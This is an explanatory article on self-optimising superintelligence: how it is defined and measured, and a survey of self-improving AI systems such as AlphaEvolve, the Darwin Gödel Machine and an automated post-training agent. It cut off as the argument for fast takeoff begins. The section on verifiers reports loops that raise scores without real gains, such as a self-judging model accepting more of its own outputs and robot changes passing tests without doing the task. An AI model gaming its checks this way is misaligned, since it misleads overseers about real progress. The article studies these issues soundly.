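# Self-optimising AI and superintelligence: what the idea means, and the arguments over whether it will come within decades

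## What is meant by a self-optimising superintelligence

A self-optimising superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that improves itself, reasons without human direction and forms new concepts, and so outdoes human experts in almost every field. The term combines two ideas that people often confuse. "Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability, while "self-optimising" describes one way for a system to reach that level or go beyond it. A system that engineers designed by hand and that never changed afterwards could therefore still be a superintelligence.

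Most current discussion is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of human writing, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions, write code and operate other software. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned and normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

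### Three abilities that can come apart

Self-optimisation means that a system changes some part of itself (its weights, its code or the method that trains it) to score better on a stated objective. A simple example is automated hyperparameter tuning, in which a training program tries different values for its own settings, such as the size of each learning step, and keeps the values that yield the most accurate model. This is a search over numbers and involves no long reasoning or new ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, lists such tuning among the weak loops of self-improvement that are arguably at work already. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger notion, in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next gain.

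Autonomous reasoning means drawing inferences, choosing next steps and correcting errors over a long task without human direction. Genewein and colleagues cite, among other feats of 2026, an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Such work takes many steps and checks, but it does not require a system to alter its own weights. It also does not require a new concept, since programmers settled long ago what a security flaw is and what a repair should do.

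Conceptual innovation means forming a new idea or representation that lets people state or solve problems they couldn't before. It is the hardest of the three to isolate in a machine. One possible example is FunSearch, in which a language model proposes short computer programs, a separate checker scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. It has produced previously unknown mathematical constructions. Genewein and colleagues describe this process as a form of algorithmic self-improvement, but it improves only the pool of candidate programs and leaves the language model unchanged. FunSearch also doesn't pursue a long plan of its own. Deciding whether a new construction amounts to a new concept requires a measure of creativity, which most definitions of superintelligence don't provide.

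### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

The oldest definition still in use comes from the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must outdo the best person at every intellectual activity. Good derived self-improvement from this definition rather than including it as a requirement. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought people had some advantages over computers to begin with. In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he credits computers with greater speed and accuracy at routine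 calculation, and people with more imagination.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence". His early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in "practically every field", and counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more briefly as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). "Practically every" and "virtually all" are a little weaker than Good's "all", which is sensible, because an intellect that surpassed people at everything except one odd skill should still count. Neither of Bostrom's definitions specifies what the intellect is made of, and AISafety.info points out that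 a human with enough technological enhancement would qualify.

Breadth separates superintelligence from the many programs that already beat people at one thing. Narrow AI performs well, sometimes better than any human, in a single domain such as chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far surpasses humans on virtually all cognitive tasks.

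### The levels of AGI

These labels suggest that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", proposes grading systems instead. It rates performance (how well a system does a task, compared with people) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). Above the lowest levels, it compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The examples below come from the paper and reflect judgements made in 2023.

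| Level of performance | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
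| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (the shapes of proteins), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this cell is ASI |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may perform better on some. By 2026, for example, Genewein and colleagues considered current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI.

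Autonomy has a separate scale with six steps: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally a fully autonomous agent. These steps describe how people use a system. More capable systems make the higher steps workable, but an owner may limit a very capable system's autonomy for safety or other reasons. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to need Virtuoso AGI or better, but added that uneven ability could justify more autonomy on particular tasks, which fits the Linux project well. A high place on this scale is therefore evidence about what a system is allowed to do as well as what it can do, while autonomous reasoning in the sense used above concerns only ability.

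Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high but below 100 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposed five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Morris and colleagues' scheme for making generality an explicit axis and for stating exactly what part autonomy plays. It criticises the scheme for giving too little detail on the link between percentiles and levels, and for leaving the choice of tests and any later revision tied to the laboratory that wrote it. The last criticism is fair, since the laboratory also builds the systems under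 test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scheme, argues that existing tests still miss much of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance.

Definitions differ in what they treat as important. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as systems that act largely by themselves and do better than people at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) recounts that leaked documents tied the term to 100 billion dollars of profit for the purposes of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It observes that such a threshold can reward a company for delay or vagueness about what its models can do. It also describes the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, a long list of mastered tasks need not show much intelligence, because a developer can raise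 performance with enough data and tuning. The confusion extends across the vocabulary of advanced AI, for which LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms.

### A formula for intelligence

All the definitions so far use human beings as the ruler. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without one. They began from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics:

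$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols stand for the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent under assessment, which may be a person, an animal or a program. All that counts is which action it takes after any history of observations and rewards.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that determines, perhaps with some randomness, what the agent observes and what reward it receives after each action. The goal is part of the environment, because the rewards define it.
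- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.
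- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula adds up how well the agent can be expected to do in every computable world, giving simpler worlds more weight. This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a question from an intelligence test. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is "add two", but with 58 if the rule is the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, which fits the first four numbers just as well. People answer 10, and that answer is marked correct, because they consider the simpler rule more likely.

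The formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outrank it, because that program picks up simple regularities in very many environments. The scale has an upper limit, set by a theoretical agent of Hutter's called AIXI, which by construction no agent can outscore. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, considers simpler ones more likely at first, updates those beliefs as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

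However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ cannot be computed. To know that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, one must rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. A short description of an environment gives an upper limit on its complexity, but one cannot in general show that no shorter description exists. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the score by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) takes up that project and calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that calculation can approach the true value without ever reaching it.

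The measure has weaknesses even in theory. The length of the shortest program depends somewhat on the reference computer, and changing the computer can alter the ranking of agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but makes the more basic objection that Occam's razor does not justify the weights. If that objection holds, the weights are a choice, and other choices would rank agents differently. It is also unclear where humans fall on the scale. Much of the brain serves the particular senses that people have, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The scale therefore cannot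 show where superhuman intelligence begins, though it does present intelligence as a continuum that extends well past the human level.

### A threshold, and some limits

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, adopt that picture and use human comparisons to define two points on it. They define AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, the same as "Competent AGI" in the levels above. An ASI must outperform large groups of experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them and finish perhaps ten times faster or more. In rough terms, it would do more in one year than a whole research field does in hundreds of thousands of person-years. It may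 consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel.

The definition limits the experts to tools from 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" alone has no fixed meaning. In the extreme case, experts with unlimited tools could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem, which they could not do with tools from 2010.

Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for superhuman ability that is general, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain. They allow that a system that matched human experts in every field but surpassed them in none would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI, since no person has ever had such a range. Morris and colleagues count a general system as an ASI if it beats every individual human, but the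 same system might fall well short of Genewein and colleagues' ASI, so two people could agree on everything a machine had done and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

The threshold is more useful as an illustration than as a test, because nobody will ever assemble the experts. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that measuring general ability beyond the human level with any finite set of tasks is an unsolved problem.

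They are equally clear that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit.

- Physics caps the speed of signals at the speed of light, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information, and bounds both how fast a computer can run and how much information a finite region can hold.
- Some experiments run in real time. Where no simulation is precise enough, as with living organisms, economies or the weather, even a very fast thinker must wait for the result.
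- Matter resists rearrangement. Finite space and energy rule out some configurations altogether, and building the rest takes time and resources.
- Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which restricts what anyone can predict or control.
- Some problems demand more computing than any practical machine could supply, although this is often true only of the worst cases, and approximate solutions can do far better.
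- Logic leaves some questions without an answer that any procedure could find, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's result on halting programs show.

The list rules out magic but leaves most practical questions open. Genewein and colleagues admit that we cannot tell from it whether an ASI could, for example, "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### What counts as a new concept

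Creativity appears in several of these definitions without much explanation. *The Creative Mind* (1990), by the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, gives a widely used account that distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combination puts familiar ideas together in a new way, as when a poet compares one thing to another or a physician thinks of the heart as a pump. Exploration finds something new within a "conceptual space", Boden's term for a structured way of thinking with its own rules, such as chess, tonal harmony or Euclidean geometry. The rules always allowed the discovery, but nobody had made it yet. Transformation changes the rules themselves, so that people can think thoughts that were impossible before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and developed geometries in which the old theorems need not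 hold.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who thinks of them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild may work out a proof that others have known for centuries, which is a real achievement but adds nothing to human knowledge. The distinction matters for language models because they are trained on so much text that it can be hard to tell whether a model came up with an idea or reproduced it from the training text.

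By this standard, conceptual innovation in the demanding sense is transformation. FunSearch looks like exploration, because people posed the problem and specified the form of a solution, and the system found a better one. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a change of rules in one space can also be described as exploration of a larger space that contains both the old rules and the new. It is still useful in arguments about machine creativity, because a system can prove a long-standing conjecture without producing a concept that makes people ask new questions.

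*What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) describes a related proposal that a superintelligence must be open-ended, meaning it keeps producing outputs that a human observer finds novel and can learn from. Novelty alone is not enough, because a stream of random digits is always new but teaches nothing. The outputs must also be more than instructive, since a good textbook can teach a great deal that is not new.

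### Three views on timing

There are three broad views on when such a system might arrive. Some researchers think it could come within years of human-level AI, or sooner, because AI that speeds up AI research would make each further advance come faster. Others expect AI to spread over decades as a "normal technology" on the scale of the internet, slowed by the need for experiments, chip factories and energy. A third group doubts that the present approach can produce such a system at all, because a system that learns from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. If so, the date depends on a method that nobody has found yet.

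## What today's AI systems can and cannot improve about themselves

No existing AI system fits the description of a self-optimising superintelligence, but several improve some part of themselves or of another AI system. They do so in such different ways that the label "self-improving" means little until one asks four questions about each:

- What does the process change: the weights, the surrounding software, the training method, or something outside the system?
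- Who sets the objective?
- What checks whether a change is an improvement?
- Does the gain make the system better at finding the next gain?

Self-improvement is recursive only if the answer to the final question is yes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Self-play inside fixed rules

DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play the board game Go. The program started from random play, with no records of human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates which side will win. A search procedure uses those suggestions to explore several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays games against itself in this way, and training then adjusts the network's weights so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose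 and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which provides better examples for the next round of training. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, AlphaGo Zero played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players.

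Each improvement in the DeepMind program's play helped it improve further, but only at Go. DeepMind's engineers wrote the search procedure and the rule for adjusting the weights, and neither changed during training. The rules of Go defined the objective and determined the winner of each game instantly and without error. Few other activities have results that can be checked so easily and reliably. However strong the program became, it could not use its skill at Go to design a better training method.

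### Proof before every change

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical design that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine makes a change only once its proof searcher has proved that the change increases expected utility, a numerical measure of how well the machine is expected to do.

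The machine begins with a set of axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its own program, its environment and its utility function. One part of the program works through possible proofs one after another. In simplified form, it is looking for a proof of this statement:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } p' \text{ now}] \; > \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } p \text{ and go on searching}]$$

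Here $p$ is the current program, $p'$ is a proposed replacement, and $U$ is the total utility the machine will collect from now on. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later, so the machine will not accept a small gain now if that would mean losing a larger one. When the search finds such a proof, the machine installs $p'$ and continues running.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, mainly because useful changes to an AI system almost never have this kind of proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests to a program that writes software. The tool's effect depends on how the underlying language model was trained and on the task, and a tool tuned for one set-up may confuse the program in another. A proof would need a formal description of the model's billions of weights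 and of every kind of task it will be given. Engineers find out whether the tool helps by trying it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems also imply that some useful rewrites may have no proof at all, and a Gödel machine would not make them.

### Propose, test, keep, repeat

Two systems from 2025 rely on experiment instead of proof. One of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, is a more general successor to FunSearch and works on whole programs. Its loop has four steps.

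1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs any version of the program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its records and shows them to a language model, which proposes edits.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the records, where they can serve as material for later edits, and the cycle starts again.

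Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that one program their system evolved schedules jobs across Google's data centres and recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Another sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The system also found a faster way to multiply certain matrices, and Genewein and colleagues credit it with improvements to chip circuits that went into production.

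The Gemini result is the interesting one for self-improvement, because Gemini is also the language model that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits. AlphaEvolve therefore made its own successor a little cheaper to train. But the loop runs through Google's engineers, who chose the problem and put the result to use, and a saving of 1 per cent in training time does not by itself make Gemini any better at proposing edits. (Whether many such savings speed up a whole company's research is a separate question.)

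The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to its own code. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. The harness initially had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

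In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the viable agents so far. It favours agents that score well and have produced few offspring, although every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The child then attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest children attempt 200 in all. A child joins the archive as long as it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. This helped because, on the line of descent that led to the best agent, scores fell at rounds 4 and 56 before later agents outscored all earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder.

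The best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the changes were practical and might have been made by a human programmer. The agent gained the ability to view particular lines of a file instead of all of it, and it began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

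The improvements also carried over to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The newer model did no better than the old one in the original harness, so much of the gain probably came from making better use of abilities the model already had. If so, the model limits how far the process can go, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A single run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks and was expensive.

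### Is the improver itself getting better?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine becomes better at improving itself. Changing its own code is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also make better changes. They tested this by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes but was never changed itself. That version improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving.

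This is real evidence, but it leaves an ambiguity. The two runs soon hold different collections of agents, so the full system may do better because it has better material to work on, rather than because it has become better at making changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a "swap test" that would separate these explanations. Let $S$ be a starting system, $I_0$ the original improver, $I_k$ the improver after $k$ rounds, and $A$ a score on tasks that played no part in development. The later improver is better if

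$$A(I_k(S)) > A(I_0(S))$$

when both have the same budget. Because both begin with the same $S$, any consistent difference must come from the improver. Showing that the improvement compounds would take a series of such tests in which the gap keeps growing.

Few studies test whether a system has become better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with the same budget. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete reruns of the loop, so in most cases a reader cannot rule out one lucky run. The claims may still be true, but a higher final score, which most papers report, is weak evidence for recursion.

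According to *Dalek* (2026), a comparison by Wang and colleagues found that automatically evolving harnesses does not consistently beat letting a model do more computing on each problem, once both have the same budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes several attempts and keeps the best, which also uses more computing per problem, so some of its gain may come from the extra computing. *Dalek* also describes STOP, a system by Zelikman and colleagues in which a program that improves other programs receives itself as input. Average performance rose from round to round when the program used GPT-4 but fell when it used weaker models, so a recursive loop can make results worse if the model inside it is not good enough.

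Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Later systems loosen some of its restrictions. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure for modification editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does, a quantity its designers call metaproductivity. That comes closer to measuring what recursive self-improvement requires, since an agent that is good at solving problems may not be good at producing successors.

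### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a loop that changes the model's weights, unlike the earlier loops involving a language model. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a model a passage of text and had it write its own study material, called a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. They then trained the model on the self-edit and asked it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. An outer training loop rewarded self-edits that led to better answers, so over time the model became better at writing material it could learn from.

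Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers. Adding study material that the model wrote before practice raised the figure to 39.7 per cent, and adding material it wrote after practice instead raised it to 47 per cent. This second gain is close to what recursive self-improvement requires, since the model got better at improving itself. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of better study material, because the same weights both write the material and learn from it, and practice changed them in both roles. The researchers also chose the passages, the questions and the reward.

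The model also tended to lose older knowledge as it learned new passages. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store many things, so an update that records one fact can disturb others. This is a serious problem for any system meant to keep rewriting its own weights for years.

### An AI system that trains another

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Amazon researchers Shi, He and colleagues (2026) automated a larger part of AI development, the post-training of a language model with 30 billion parameters (weights). Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The model came from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the task was a public competition on logic puzzles, such as working out the hidden rule that turns one string of bits into another.

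Each of the four rounds used eight identical coding agents. One reran the standard recipe to show how much scores vary by chance, and each of the others tried a different kind of change, such as altering the mix of training data or the training schedule. The agents edited the code, launched the training jobs, fixed failures and tested the results. Another agent then summarised the round, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search policy for the next one, which listed the best settings so far and the approaches that had failed. No one intervened between the initial set-up and the final submission.

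| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, human-written baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model's final score of 0.86 ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, just behind the best human submission at 0.87. The gain over the baseline was modest, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes, but the baseline was already a sound recipe that people had prepared.

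In round 3, the agents pushed the internal score to a record high, mostly by training harder on one type of puzzle that looked weak, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. In round 4, the system instead looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if the internal score fell. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That seems too generous, because people had already given the meta agent fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores. It applied those instructions sensibly, which is useful in a research assistant.

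The leaderboard score, which Shi and colleagues call "held-out", is also a little less independent than that term suggests, because the system checked the leaderboard after each round and used it to guide the search. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a clean test would use puzzles that had played no part in choosing between recipes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a single campaign with one model and one benchmark. They also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they had no human result to compare with, so those runs show only that the loop can run at such sizes.

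The experiment is less recursive than the word "self-improvement" suggests, because the agents improved the Nemotron model, which did not take over their job in the next round. Every round also started from the same human-checked code. An earlier version, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, had failed because unnoticed variation accumulated along with the intended changes. So the system worked partly because its designers prevented the unrestricted accumulation of changes that an intelligence explosion would need. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later system that post-trains much smaller models, outperformed the earlier automated systems it was compared with on all four models it tried. On one of them, it came close to the manufacturer's own version at writing code. This suggests that the approach can work outside a single competition, although TrainExplorer also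 trains a different model from the one doing the work.

### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper by Duan and colleagues dated 10 September 2026, sets out a scale for comparing such systems. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its researchers come from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among others. The levels are roughly as follows, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

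1. The system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
2. It chooses how to improve itself.
3. It works out what new information or experience it needs, and acquires it.
4. It keeps adapting to changes after its release.
5. It improves the methods by which AI improves.

An improvement counts as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and carries over to the system's successors, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers has not improved itself.

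In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and repair code for robot skills in a simulator. They place their system at the first three levels of the scale and make no claim to the fifth, because the skill improves while the model that writes it stays the same. Repairing the previous version beat rewriting it from scratch in all eight controlled trials, but it beat the best of several fresh attempts in only five of the eight. Some of the apparent learning in these loops therefore comes from trying several times and keeping the best result.

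The scale describes stages but gives no timetable. Duan and colleagues expect software to move up it more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and warn that the process would be pointless if developing and testing each new model cost more than the improvement was worth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

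Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, was much harsher in the same article. He dismissed as nonsense the idea that AI will "magically" start producing better and better AI, and argued that real recursive self-improvement would require a system to enhance its training and its hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. Separate systems already do parts of this, each working on a problem that people selected. A-Evolve-Training improves a training recipe, and AlphaEvolve has improved chip circuits. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also calls the improvement of components under human direction "a radically different achievement" from a process that sustains itself. Nobody knows how hard it would be to join the parts together, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

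People still have the most control over deciding what to improve. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designs variations of AI models and tests them. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that it improved one component by 0.97 points on a standard test, compared with 0.34 for a human design. But Xu Weixian, one of its creators, said the initial purpose and core ideas always come from people. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open language model for mathematics and search, rates AI's independence in research work on a five-level scale. Running experiments is at level 4, where AI plans and carries out work within goals that people set. AI has the least independence in designing model architectures and learning algorithms, the work most likely to produce a much better AI system. That work is at level 2, where AI follows steps that people specify.

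### Why a general model still falls short

Despite these limits, modern language models are not narrow AI. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, whereas a language model can write software, translate, summarise a legal contract and discuss a medical scan with the same weights. Breadth is no longer the obvious thing missing, but language models still fall short of a self-optimising superintelligence for three other reasons.

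The abilities of today's AI systems are uneven, or "jagged", as researchers often say. A model may do better than most experts at one task and worse than a child at another that looks no harder. Bai and colleagues cite an early evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, controlled a robot. It received camera images, the robot's position and task instructions, and chose each movement in turn. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials, far more than two other language models but a dismal result by human standards. Meanwhile, Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Unevenness matters for self-improvement because research involves different kinds of work that depend on one another. If a system is superb at writing code but poor at choosing experiments, people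 must still choose them, which limits the speed of the whole process.

A model also starts each conversation without having learned anything from earlier ones, because its weights stay fixed during use. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing older skills. People do this all the time. For example, an engineer who spends a month on a difficult machine understands it better by the end and can apply some of that understanding to the next machine.

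Developers partly work around the problem by storing experience outside the weights. EmbodiedEvo, another robot system that Bai and colleagues describe, practised on one scene per task and saved written lessons and reusable code. This raised its success rate on new scenes from 8.5 to 30.17 per cent, and the same material also helped two other models. Such notes are easier for people to inspect than weights. However, the model must consult them each time, at an average cost of $5.73 per attempt in this case, and they help only with what a person or model has written down. It is an open question whether better notes could eventually replace learning in the weights. Self-adapting models address the problem more directly, but they can forget what they learned earlier.

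The remaining weakness of these systems is that they depend on verifiers, which are automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Every success in this section had one: the rules of Go, an evaluator program, a set of coding tests, questions with known answers or a competition leaderboard. Without a reliable check, a loop can raise its score without getting better at the task. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model judging its own outputs accepted more and more of them, while the share that were correct did not change. They also cite a robotics study in which changes kept passing their tests although the robot never completed the task.

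Much of AI research has no quick check of this sort. A test suite can show that a program works, but no comparable test can show that a research direction will produce useful results in three years, or that a benchmark has stopped measuring anything important. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code for Anthropic's systems, but developers must still check it because the AI too often invents something that does not work. Better verifiers would let self-improvement work on more tasks, and AI may help to build them. But someone must then establish that each new verifier is right, and an AI system is poorly suited to checking its own work.

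The table sets each system against the four questions, with an ordinary language model for comparison.

| System | What changes | Who sets the objective | What checks the result | Does the gain make a better improver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Weights of a Go-playing network | DeepMind, through the rules of Go | The result of each game | Only within Go: better play gives better training games, but the training method is fixed |
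| Gödel machine (theory, 2003) | Any part of its own code | Its designer, through a utility function | A formal proof | Yes in theory, since it can rewrite its own search; nobody has built a practical one |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs for problems people choose | The user | An evaluator program | Slightly and indirectly: it cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own harness; the model stays fixed | Researchers, through coding benchmarks | Scores on coding tasks | Probably to some extent, but without a swap test |
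| Self-adapting language models (2025) | Their own weights | Researchers | Questions with known answers | Yes on a narrow task, with forgetting as a serious limit |
| A-Evolve-Training (2026) | Another model's weights and the search policy | Researchers and the competition | An internal test and a public leaderboard | Not shown: the search policy improves, but the agents doing the work stay the same |
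| General language model in ordinary use | Usually only the text and notes it works with | The user and the developer | The user, or tests where they exist | No, unless developers use its work to train a successor |

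## The case that self-improving superintelligence could come within years

People who expect superintelligence soon accept that today's AI systems only partly improve themselves and that humans still choose what to improve. They expect this to change once AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, because each generation of systems would then build a better one. The reasoning about what would happen next is sixty years old, but the belief that AI is close to that point is recent and depends on trends in computing power and on what AI companies report about their own work.

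### Good's argument, premise by premise

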